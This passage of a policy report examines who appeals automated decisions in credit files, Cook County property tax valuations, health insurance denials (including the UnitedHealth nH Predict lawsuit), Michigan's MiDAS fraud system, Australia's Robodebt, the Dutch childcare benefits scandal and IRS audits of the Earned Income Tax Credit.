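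All these disputes are about facts in a file, such as whether a debt belongs to the person or a payment was late, not whether the lender's model treats those facts sensibly. An adverse action notice directs people towards this kind of dispute, as the FTC explained to the US Senate, but does not offer an appeal against the model.

Suppose a lender's model greatly overestimates the risk of lending to people who recently moved to the United States and have short credit histories. A careful borrower in this group whose credit file is accurate has no error to dispute, even if the prediction is badly wrong. They can sue if they suspect illegal discrimination, but a notice that cites "limited credit experience" gives them little evidence.

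Even people with errors in their files may gain little by correcting them. In the FTC's study, only 52 of the 262 people with disputes to file moved to a better risk category for a car loan. For the rest, the corrections might still matter to a lender with a different cut-off. Someone whose low score comes from accurate negative entries generally has to wait seven years for them to drop off the file.

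## Do better-off people appeal property valuations and insurance denials more?

Homeowners in the richest neighbourhoods in and around Chicago appeal their property valuations about four times as often as those in the poorest. Very few health insurance denials lead to an appeal. The official figures leave out patients' income and education, so they cannot show whether better-off patients appeal more.

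Some of the best evidence on who contests automated decisions comes from property tax appeals. Large US counties use statistical models to value homes, any owner can appeal, and official records show who did and what they won. Owners can also challenge the model's valuation when the facts it used were accurate, which a credit dispute doesn't allow.

### How a model sets a tax bill

Most US local governments tax homeowners each year in proportion to their home's value. Nobody knows a home's market value until it sells, so an official called an assessor estimates it. Equitable Growth's *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments cause the tax burden to fall* gives the example of a town with a 1% tax, where the owner of a home worth $200,000 should pay $2,000 a year. If the assessor values the home at $300,000, the owner pays $3,000.

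Large counties have too many homes to inspect, so they use automated valuation models. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) describes the usual approach, a conventional statistical model that estimates how much each feature of a home adds to its price and then adjusts for location. Some places use rougher methods, such as raising every value in an area by the same percentage.

Cook County, which includes Chicago, has 1.6 million residential properties and normally revalues each one every three years. The Cook County Treasurer's Office reports in *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) that assessors often lack important information, such as a home's condition or interior features. Owners have a month to appeal to the assessor after the new values come out. Once the assessor has dealt with those appeals, owners have another month to appeal to the Board of Review, a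 separate county body. Filing with the Board is free, and its staff offer help. Owners who still disagree can go to a state board or to court, but either can take years.

### Small gaps between neighbours

Avenancio-León and Howard compared assessors' valuations with sale prices across most of the United States. Relative to market value, Black owners' homes were valued 12.7% higher than those of white owners taxed by the same local governments. For Black and Hispanic owners together, just over half of the gap arose between neighbourhoods, because valuations responded too little to local differences that affect prices. The rest arose between homes in the same neighbourhood and persisted at every income level.

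To find out whether appeals contributed, they examined appeals to the Cook County assessor from 2002 to 2015. They compared owners in the same year and the same small area, typically with about 1,200 residents.

| | County average | Difference for Black owners |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of appealing in a given year | 14.6% | −1.1 percentage points |
| Chance of winning an appeal | 67.4% | −2.2 percentage points |
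| Size of a successful reduction | 12.0% | −0.48 percentage points |

These differences are small, but they compound. If white owners' figures equalled the county averages, appeals would reduce their valuations by an average of 1.18% a year (14.6% × 67.4% × 12.0%) and Black owners' valuations by about 1.01%. This rough calculation gives a gap of 0.17 percentage points, close to the 0.20 that Avenancio-León and Howard estimated directly.

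The typical owner in Cook County keeps a home for about 14 years. Over that time, a yearly gap of 0.20 points would add up to 2.8%, or about half the difference in valuations between Black and white neighbours. Avenancio-León and Howard call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate because it ignores how one appeal might affect the decision to file the next.

They suggest that Black owners may have less confidence that public institutions will serve them, but had no data on owners' attitudes. In the fraud cases Raval studied, distrust of government did not seem to explain why victims in minority areas complained less.

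### Large gaps between rich and poor neighbourhoods

The Treasurer's Office analysed more than two million appeals that homeowners and businesses filed from 2021 to 2023. The appeal rate for homes rose steadily with neighbourhood income.

| Median household income in the neighbourhood | Share of home valuations that owners appealed |
|---|---|
| Below $50,000 | 11% |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 19% |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 25% |
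| $100,000 to $149,999 | 35% |
| $150,000 or more | 46% |

Owners in higher-income areas also won more often and received larger reductions. Owners in mostly white neighbourhoods appealed more than those in mostly Black or Latino neighbourhoods with similar incomes. The study did not examine education.

The income gap is far larger than the 1.1-point difference between Black and white neighbours. Neighbours tend to own homes of similar value, receive new valuations at the same time and may hear about appeals from each other, so their similar appeal rates are unsurprising.

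These figures include owners whose valuations were fair or too low, so they don't measure how often owners with a reason to appeal do so. The Treasurer's Office notes that the 2021 revaluation lowered many valuations in poorer parts of Chicago, which probably left fewer owners there with a reason to appeal. Richer owners also stand to save more. A 12% reduction saves about $1,200 on a $10,000 tax bill but only $240 on a $2,000 bill.

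The way the office counted appeals may also exaggerate the gap. It counted an appeal once for each property it covered, so a joint appeal for a large condominium building could add hundreds to the total. This may partly explain why the appeal rate was 96% in the Loop, a wealthy district in central Chicago, and 3.4% in West Englewood, a poor and mostly Black area.

But poorer owners' lack of good grounds probably does not explain the whole difference. The Treasurer's Office cites a 2017 investigation by the Chicago Tribune and University of Chicago researchers, which found that wealthier owners appealed more even though the assessor was more likely to have undervalued their homes, leaving many of them with weaker grounds for appeal. Valuations have improved considerably since a new assessor took office in late 2018, but in 2023 cheaper homes were still valued higher relative to their market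 price than expensive ones.

Businesses appeal more than any group of homeowners in the table. They contested 64% of their valuations from 2021 to 2023, compared with 27% for homes. The owners of 47% of business properties appealed in all three years, compared with only 11% of homeowners. Businesses are the "repeat players" that Galanter described, and they can hire specialists and stand to save large sums.

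### How a correct reduction raises other people's bills

In Illinois, local governments decide how much money to raise and then divide the bill among property owners according to the value of their property. When one owner's share falls, the others pay more.

Suppose a town raises $220,000 a year in property tax from 100 homes, each worth $200,000. A fair bill would be $2,200 per home. The town's model values 60 homes correctly but puts the other 40 at $250,000. The total assessed value is $22 million, so the tax rate is 1%.

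Twenty of the 40 overvalued owners appeal, and the assessor correctly reduces their valuations to $200,000. The total falls to $21 million, and the town has to raise the rate to about 1.05% to collect the same amount.

| | Before appeals | After 20 owners appeal | If all 40 had appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvalued owners who appeal | $2,500 | $2,095 | $2,200 |
| Overvalued owners who do not appeal | $2,500 | $2,619 | (none) |
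| Correctly valued owners | $2,000 | $2,095 | $2,200 |

The assessor decided all 20 appeals correctly. Yet the overvalued owners who did not appeal now pay $419 more than a fair bill, up from $300. The correctly valued owners also pay more, but they have less reason to complain, because other people's overvaluations had kept their bills too low.

Some places fix the tax rate instead of the total amount collected. There, successful appeals reduce the government's revenue but do not immediately raise anyone else's bill.

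### Did appeals make the tax more regressive?

The Cook County Treasurer's Office concluded that appeals had made the county's property tax more regressive. A property tax is regressive if owners of cheaper homes pay a larger percentage of their home's value than owners of expensive ones. Appeals raised homeowners' bills by nearly 10% in neighbourhoods with a median income below $50,000 and by about 5% in those with a median income of $150,000 or more.

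Most of the money came from business appeals, which cut businesses' tax bills by about $3.3 billion over the three years. Of that, $1.9 billion shifted to homeowners. The rest was in special development districts, which collected less tax as a result. In the years when the assessor revalued their homes, owners who appealed still paid about 7% more on average after everyone's appeals, and those who didn't paid about 14% more.

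Suburban Chicagoland's *The $2 Billion Wealth Transfer* (2025) compares two parts of Chicago. In one section of Gage Park, a low-income, mostly Latino area, 5.2% of homeowners appealed and bills rose by nearly 23%. In one section of North Center, a high-income, mostly white area, 60% appealed and bills rose by less than 15%.

Such differences have causes besides appeal rates. Homeowners' bills rose more in Chicago than in the suburbs because businesses make up a larger share of the city's tax base, so businesses' reductions left more for homeowners to pay.

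Some of the extra tax on Chicago homeowners resulted from correct reductions in business valuations, as in the invented town. An independent analysis for the county, summarised by the Treasurer's Office, found that the assessor had overvalued Chicago's businesses as a whole. The Board of Review's reductions brought their total value to the right level, but left the most valuable properties undervalued. In the southern suburbs, the Board cut business valuations too far.

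Earlier research on Cook County also found that appeals favoured owners of expensive homes. Robert Ross found that appeals usually reduced the values of more expensive properties, according to Chicago Policy Review's *How Rising Property Taxes Engender Regressive Taxation* (2018). A 2013 study by Daniel McMillen, cited by Avenancio-León and Howard, found that appeals brought valuations closer to the county's target overall but made the tax more regressive, largely because few appeals came from owners of the most overvalued properties.

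A more accurate model also helps owners who never appeal. In *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms*, the Cook County Assessor's Office cites a University of Chicago study that credits the new assessor's valuations with lowering taxes on low- and middle-priced homes. The office also blames the Board of Review for moving 3% to 4% of the tax base back onto homes each year through business appeals. This is one side's account, as the two bodies have long disagreed about how to value businesses.

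### How often patients appeal insurance denials

A US health insurer can deny prior authorization, which is advance approval that a doctor requests for a treatment. It can also deny a claim, which is a bill for care the patient has already received. The patient or the doctor can appeal to the insurer. If the insurer still refuses to pay, the patient can sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer, which is called an external appeal.

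KFF, a health policy organisation, analyses the figures that insurers report to the federal government. Its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people without insurance from an employer or a public programme. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that serve more than half of the people in Medicare, the public programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

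| 2024 | Marketplace plans: claims after treatment | Medicare Advantage: requests before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 451 million | 52.8 million |
| Denied, at least in part | 85 million (19%) | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of denials appealed | About 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | About one-third | 80.7% |

The marketplace column covers only claims from doctors and hospitals in the insurer's network. Marketplace customers also filed at least 5,881 external appeals, equal to about 4% of the appeals that insurers had rejected.

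The 99.7% of patients who didn't appeal include some who had nothing to appeal, such as those whose clinic sent the same bill twice. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, made up 25% of the reasons that marketplace insurers reported for denials. Another 36% fell under "other", and only 5% concerned whether the care was medically necessary.

The appeal rate also varies by insurer. Among large Medicare Advantage companies, it ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Patients' income and education are unlikely to account for a twelvefold difference. The companies differ in which treatments require approval and in their relationships with doctors.

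### Why reversals do not reveal the error rate

When insurers reverse four out of five denials on appeal, it is tempting to conclude that four out of five denials are wrong. The Medicare Advantage figures do not support this. Out of every 1,000 denials:

- patients or doctors appealed 115;
- insurers reversed 93 of those and upheld 22;
- nobody appealed the other 885.

If every appeal reached the right answer, the error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 denials that were not appealed were correct, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

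Doctors may choose the strongest cases to appeal, which would leave fewer errors among the unappealed denials. But patients who are very ill, or who do not know that they can appeal, may drop good cases. The reversal rate alone cannot be used to tell which is happening.

A denial that is reversed on appeal may have been right on the evidence available at the time. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. Even then, the patient may have waited longer for treatment.

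Estimating the error rate would require independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, as in the audit of refused unemployment claims.

### Being denied, knowing about appeals, appealing and winning

Insurers report the federal figures as totals, without the income or education of the people counted. Because Medicaid covers people with low incomes, comparing it with other types of insurance gives a rough idea of how income might matter.

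The table's first and last rows come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which analyses 2025 figures from the largest insurers. These rows cover non-urgent requests for approval before treatment. The middle row comes from KFF's 2023 consumer survey and covers everyone in Medicare, not just those in private plans.

| | Marketplace | Medicaid | Medicare |
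|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| People who knew they could appeal to an outside body | 34% | 45% | 58% |
| Appeals that reversed the denial | 43% | 47% | 67% |

People in Medicaid were more likely to know about appeals than marketplace customers were, even though people in Medicaid generally have lower incomes. The comparison can't isolate the effect of income, though, because the programmes have different rules and many marketplace customers also have modest incomes. In the survey as a whole, 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to an external appeal, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they did not.

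People who know they can appeal often don't. In the same survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Not all of these problems were denials, so this figure isn't the rate at which people appeal denials either.

The difference in success may come from the rules rather than the patients. When a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, a federal inspector general's office has suggested that this encourages plans to review their denials more carefully. The other two markets have no such automatic medical review. An automatic second review also helps people who would have given up after the plan rejected their appeal, whatever their education.

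The 67% success rate for Medicare Advantage is not directly comparable with the 80.7% from the year before, because the 2025 figures cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent requests. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so readers cannot tell from the new figures whether patients appealed more often.

Comparing richer and poorer patients is difficult because doctors and hospital staff can handle appeals for them. A poor patient at a hospital with staff who handle appeals could do better than a well-educated patient whose doctor has no time to appeal. To separate the effect of this help from the effect of patients' own income and education, researchers would need to link insurers' records to data on both and know who wrote each appeal.

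### What is known about AI in denials

Insurers already use automated systems to process claims, but the public knows very little about these systems, according to KFF. The federal figures do not record whether software, a nurse or a doctor made each decision, so it is impossible to tell from them how many denials involved AI or whether patients appeal those denials less often.

Fast responses to requests for approval are an indirect sign of automation. In 2025, the median response to a non-urgent request took about a day, although the rules allowed two weeks or more. KFF attributes this speed at least partly to technology such as AI and electronic forms. In January 2026, Medicare itself began testing AI for approving selected treatments in six states. Some states have passed laws requiring a human to be involved when an insurer denies a claim. New AI tools also help doctors and patients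 write appeals.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Much of what the public knows about AI in coverage decisions comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from the company's subsidiary naviHealth. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the tool compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital.

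In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, in place of doctors to end coverage, and they want to represent other customers in a class action. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until his death.

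The company denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need. Optum says coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter points out that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, we could infer almost nothing from them about the denials that patients didn't appeal.

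A Senate investigation provides stronger evidence that denials increased. Its 2024 report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The timing fits the families' account, but the company could have changed other policies in the same period, so the increase alone does not prove that the tool caused it.

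Potter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, a person could have signed every denial and still had little freedom to disagree with the tool. The same difficulty arises under EU law in judging how strongly a lender "draws" on a credit score.

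The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports the main ruling so far. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The company had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the remaining dispute is whether it kept that promise, not whether the tool's predictions were accurate.

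In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how its internal AI review board oversaw it. The company must also disclose documents on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of staff who recommended care. But it can withhold the tool's source code, data and rules, which the court considered irrelevant to a breach-of-contract claim, so even with lawyers and a court order, the families will not see exactly how the tool produced its predictions.

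In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed rate" doctrine, which can block lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. The families' lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the request came too late. One way they calculate damages is by the extra premiums customers paid for doctors' reviews they allegedly did not receive. Customers who never appealed a denial could also receive money under this method.

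The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to approve the class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after the families sued. Humana, another customer of naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. Cigna is defending a separate one over a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second.

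## What happens when automated systems cut benefits or tax credits?

Most people who depend on unemployment benefits, childcare benefits or tax credits for low-paid workers have little money, so comparing rich and poor areas, as researchers did with property tax appeals, reveals little here. It is more useful to compare people who get help from a lawyer, adviser or caseworker with people who do not.

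TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI* (2024) estimates that AI helps decide some basic aspect of life for all 92 million Americans with incomes below twice the federal poverty line. It reaches 73 million of them through Medicaid, 42 million through food assistance and 1.1 million through unemployment insurance. The advocacy group defines AI broadly and counts everyone a system might affect, so these figures do not show how many people lost benefits they were entitled to.

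Poverty also limits how long people can wait for a result. A homeowner who appeals a valuation can often pay the bill and hope for a refund, but a parent whose childcare benefit stops in September still has to pay the childminder that month. In the 2021 fiscal year, US tax audits of people with incomes below $50,000 took 340 days on average, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Someone with a strong case may have to borrow, move or give up a job long before winning.

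### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that processed claims and decided whether claimants had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that until August 2015 the software made many of these findings without human review, on claims dating as far back as 2007. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who missed the ten-day deadline could be found to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of four times the disputed benefits.

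MiDAS could send a claimant five or six notices about eligibility and then a separate fraud notice for each (Michigan Public, 2015). But the state's Auditor General found that the agency had never notified many of the people it accused (Michigan Public, 2016). A second audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, 2016).

The audits do not show what share of accused people appealed. According to FOX 17 (2016), the queue for a hearing peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, but that included cases that were not about fraud. People who reached a judge usually won, as judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. Winning did not always end the state's claims, however, and Blanche Jackson still faced a demand for $4,000 after she won an appeal.

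Michigan later re-examined 22,427 of the fully automated findings and decided that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to the Michigan Building and Construction Trades Council's *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The reversal rate on appeal is usually weak evidence about cases that nobody appeals, as with insurance denials. In Michigan, though, the findings in the review were wrong about as often as those that reached a judge.

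The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had looked at that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, or staff may have handled cases with better evidence, but nearly half of the fraud findings it reviewed that year were still wrong.

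Outsiders drew attention to the fault. Steve Gray, a law professor and advocate for claimants, reported the system to the US Department of Labor with a colleague in 2015. State auditors and local journalists documented more errors, and a member of Congress, Sander Levin, called for a full review of the automated findings. Bridge Michigan reports that the governor put Gray in charge of the agency in 2019. Work on a $78 million replacement for the software did not begin until 2022, according to Dale (2023), a later director.

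### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic. It looked for overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), Australian financial regulator APRA's summary of the public inquiry.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The software spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman receives benefits for 13 fortnights while she has no work, and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If her benefit falls by 40 cents for each dollar she earns, the software calculates an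 overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, even though she owes nothing.

The government wrote to people and asked them to confirm or correct their income. If they did not reply, it could use the average. People might have to find payslips from several years earlier to prove the average wrong. Some could not reply because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Markers on people's files should have kept the most vulnerable out of the scheme, but these often lapsed.

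Very few debts reached the tribunal that hears benefit appeals. Terry Carney, a law professor who decided some of the cases as a tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with 0.05% of the unlawful debts. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister said the public inquiry had counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging. That is 0.09% of the roughly 470,000 debts that the government agreed to refund in 2020. Neither figure includes people who asked only for an internal review, which was required before an appeal to the tribunal.

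In March 2017 Carney gave the first of five tribunal decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The Canberra Times explains that an appeal would have moved the cases to a higher level of the tribunal, where the decisions would have become public. The inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The New Daily (2023) reported that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted never having read a key 2017 ruling.

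The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, had already taken Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later made 57 recommendations, several of them meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions.

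### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software selected people for checks and staff made the decisions. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry report, describes a model that was trained on correct and incorrect benefit applications and flagged suspicious ones. Staff then asked those applicants for more evidence. The model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a factor, which the data protection authority found discriminatory.

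Much of the harm came from what followed a check. If staff found a small error, such as a missing signature, the tax authority could reclaim a whole year of childcare benefit. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest benefits and so faced the largest debts. Between 2012 and 2019, the authority also accused 25,000 to 35,000 people of malice or gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan. When it later checked a random sample of these accusations, 94% did not meet present-day standards.

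The best figures on who contested a decision cover 235 parents who used the same childminder agency. A fraud team had singled out the agency, so the figures do not show how people respond to the risk model. In 2014 the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, stopped benefits for all 235 parents and, after checks, restored them for 14. Its 2018 letter to the National Ombudsman, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, reports what had happened to the other 221 by May 2018.

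| Outcome | Parents |
|---|---|
| Objected and received at least part of the benefit | 115 |
| Objected and received nothing | 27 |
| Objected and had no final result yet | 24 |
| Never objected | 55 |
| **Total** | **221** |

Three-quarters of these parents objected, a far higher share than in most of the evidence on disputes. They had a lot of money at stake, they used the same agency, and one lawyer represented many of them.

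*Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), an investigation for the Ombudsman, found that the authority did not tell parents in its letters which documents were missing or wrong. In 41% of the objections, the authority missed the legal deadline by an average of 18 months. Meanwhile, parents had to keep paying for childcare to keep their claim to the benefit. At €400 a month, 18 months of childcare costs €7,200. Parents who could not pay from September onwards also lost the benefit for the previous eight months, because the authority required them to have paid the full year's costs. By November 2014, about half of the parents had left the childcare agency.

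The authority counted all 55 parents who never objected as having had no right to the benefit, and declined to apologise to them. The letter gives no separate evidence that they were ineligible. Of the parents who objected and had a final result, 81% won at least part of the money. Those who didn't object may have had weaker cases on average, but probably at least one of them had a good case.

A lawyer's complaint about seven delayed objections led to the Ombudsman's investigation. Members of parliament and journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then kept asking questions until the state secretary accepted in June 2019 that the authority had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. By the end of that year, 280 of the 287 parents then in the case had received compensation, probably including most of those who had never objected.

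Parents who objected to decisions under the wider compensation scheme also had to wait, often for a year or more, according to a document published by the Eerste Kamer (2022), the Dutch senate.

### Audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the incomes of low-paid American workers. The IRS told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that it selects returns for audit using risk-scoring models that draw on data from other agencies. It then sends a letter asking for proof, for example that a child lives with the person claiming the credit.

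If nobody replies, software can take the case from the first letter to closure without an examiner ever seeing it. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Low-Income Taxpayers Encounter Communication Barriers That Hinder Correspondence Audit Resolution* describes what happened in the 2019 fiscal year to people with incomes below $50,000, most of whom had claimed the credit. For every 1,000 of them whom the IRS audited by post:

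- 350 never replied, and for about 49 of those the post office had returned the first letter as undeliverable;
- 30 had professional help during the audit, although 550 had used a professional to prepare the tax return.

People who do not reply lose the credit. They can ask the IRS to reopen the audit or take the case to the US Tax Court, and some do. Of the requests to reopen postal audits in 2019, 44% came from cases the IRS had closed because it had no record of a reply or because its letters had been returned. Some of the people who did not contest the decision probably knew they did not qualify, so the non-response rate does not measure how many people wrongly lost the credit.

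Replying to the IRS's letters can be difficult. Tax professionals told Bloomberg Law that the letters are too vague for recipients to tell what the IRS doubts. The letters give a general phone number, and in 2019 staff answered about 392,000 of the 1.1 million calls to it. Families who share custody of a child or live with grandparents may struggle to produce the right documents.

In field audits, by contrast, an examiner deals with the person directly and has to follow up if they do not respond. The IRS also searches other records if its post comes back. Field audits took 41 hours on average and audits at IRS offices took 11, compared with about two hours for postal audits of people with low incomes. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #09* records that the IRS has refused to give each person audited by post a named examiner. The IRS argues that replacing postal audits with meetings would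 greatly reduce the number of audits it can carry out and could let billions of dollars in wrongly claimed credits through. This is a serious argument against meeting everyone, but it is much weaker against sending a second letter or phoning before closing a case.

### What a representative adds

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's 2019 figures do not include the results needed to compare people who had a representative with people who did not. Even with those results, the comparison could mislead. A free legal clinic with little time may choose the strongest cases, and people who look for help early may also keep better records. Both would make representation look more effective than it is. But some people look for a lawyer only when their case is complicated or has already gone wrong, which would make representation look less effective. People who never received their letter also have no reason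 to look for help.

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) describes what helpers do. The researchers interviewed applicants, caseworkers, lawyers and officials about housing assistance near Boston and land and housing schemes near Chennai, India. Algorithms did not make the decisions in these programs. The researchers wanted to understand how people already contest decisions, before governments automate more of them.

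One woman near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, won an appeal after the housing authority refused to give her family priority. Her caseworker understood the refusal and guided her through the process. She still did not know why the authority had refused her, and she said she would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anybody. Her case shows that a person can win without understanding the explanation if somebody else does, and that winning does not necessarily make people more willing to challenge the next decision.

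Helpers also change how people make their case. A tenant about to lose housing assistance may just apologise for what happened and promise it will not happen again. A lawyer might instead show that the tenant is being treated for anxiety and depression and propose changing that treatment, which gives the authority a reason to reconsider. Near Chennai, workers from a local organisation kept copies of applications and had officials sign and date them, so the officials could not later deny receiving the applications.

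Karusala and colleagues conclude that clear information is necessary but not enough. Their study cannot show how much difference help makes, because they recruited many of the Boston applicants through lawyers and caseworkers. But it suggests why an explanation written only for the person affected by the decision may achieve little. A useful letter would also give a caseworker the facts and legal grounds needed to appeal.

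### Do individual appeals correct faulty systems?

An agency that keeps losing appeals should learn that its system is faulty and have a reason to fix it. In Michigan and Australia, appeals revealed the faults long before anyone acted on them. Michigan's judges mentioned problems with the software's data in many decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge's finding that the Australian government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them.

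Losing appeals can cost an agency little when few people appeal. Suppose an agency raises 100,000 unlawful debts of A$2,000 each, and 100 people appeal and win. The agency gives up A$200,000 and can still try to collect the other A$199.8 million. Unless the law requires the agency to apply a ruling to similar cases, losing those appeals costs it far less than changing the system.

In the Netherlands, appeals made matters worse for years, because each parent who lost helped to strengthen the rule against later parents. The government's lawyer advised in 2009 that the tax authority could reclaim only part of the benefit. The authority chose the harsher approach and sought court rulings to confirm it, much as Galanter would expect of a repeat player. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the approach. In 2012, when a state secretary wanted to treat one group of parents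 more gently, officials replied that the latest ruling left no legal alternative.

Some individual cases did help other people. In March 2017 the Council of State condemned the way the authority had stopped benefits, and five more parents from the childminder agency received money after a reassessment. In October 2019 the Council stopped supporting the recovery of a full year's benefit, although ministers had decided two weeks earlier to move to partial repayments. Amato's case helped end income averaging. Unlike most of the Australian tribunal's decisions, these decisions were public and came from courts that the government could not easily ignore.

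Less visible appeals also mattered, because lawyers who handled several cases noticed a pattern that no single claimant could see and took it to an ombudsman or a federal department. This works only if the same adviser sees enough cases. If a hundred people appeal alone, each may win without anyone realising that they had the same problem.

Class actions combine such cases. In June 2026 Australia's Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for victims of Robodebt, after lawyers reopened a 2021 settlement that, SBS reports, had not taken account of what the public inquiry later uncovered. People had to register but did not have to prove their cases individually, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme had wrongly accused hundreds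 of thousands of people, though some may not have been eligible for this money.

A case in Florida changed what the state must tell people. Three residents sued in August 2023 over letters ending their Medicaid coverage. The case concerned the letters, so it does not show how far software made the decisions to end coverage. According to Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), the state argued that the letters did not need to give facts about the individual or explain the law. Its reasons were that the public is presumed to know the law and that people could get more information from a call centre or local office.

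In January 2026 a federal judge rejected this defence, finding that the letters "border on the incomprehensible", as Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026) report in *Case Explainer*. The judge ordered Florida to send proper notices to roughly 500,000 people, according to WLRN's *Court rules Florida Medicaid termination letters fly in face of federal law* (2026). Future letters must explain more specifically how the state calculated a person's income and what the limits are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate* (2026).

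An appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, according to *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the National Health Law Program. Three people with lawyers won clearer letters for hundreds of thousands who had never complained. The ruling does not decide who qualifies for Medicaid, so anyone who finds a mistake in their new letter still has to challenge it.

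## Can workers challenge decisions made by platforms and employers?

Delivery and taxi apps use software to offer people jobs, set their pay and sometimes block their accounts. Some European couriers and drivers have won explanations or money, or got their accounts back, usually with help from a union or campaign group. Outside platform work, hardly anyone has brought a case about an employer's automated decisions.

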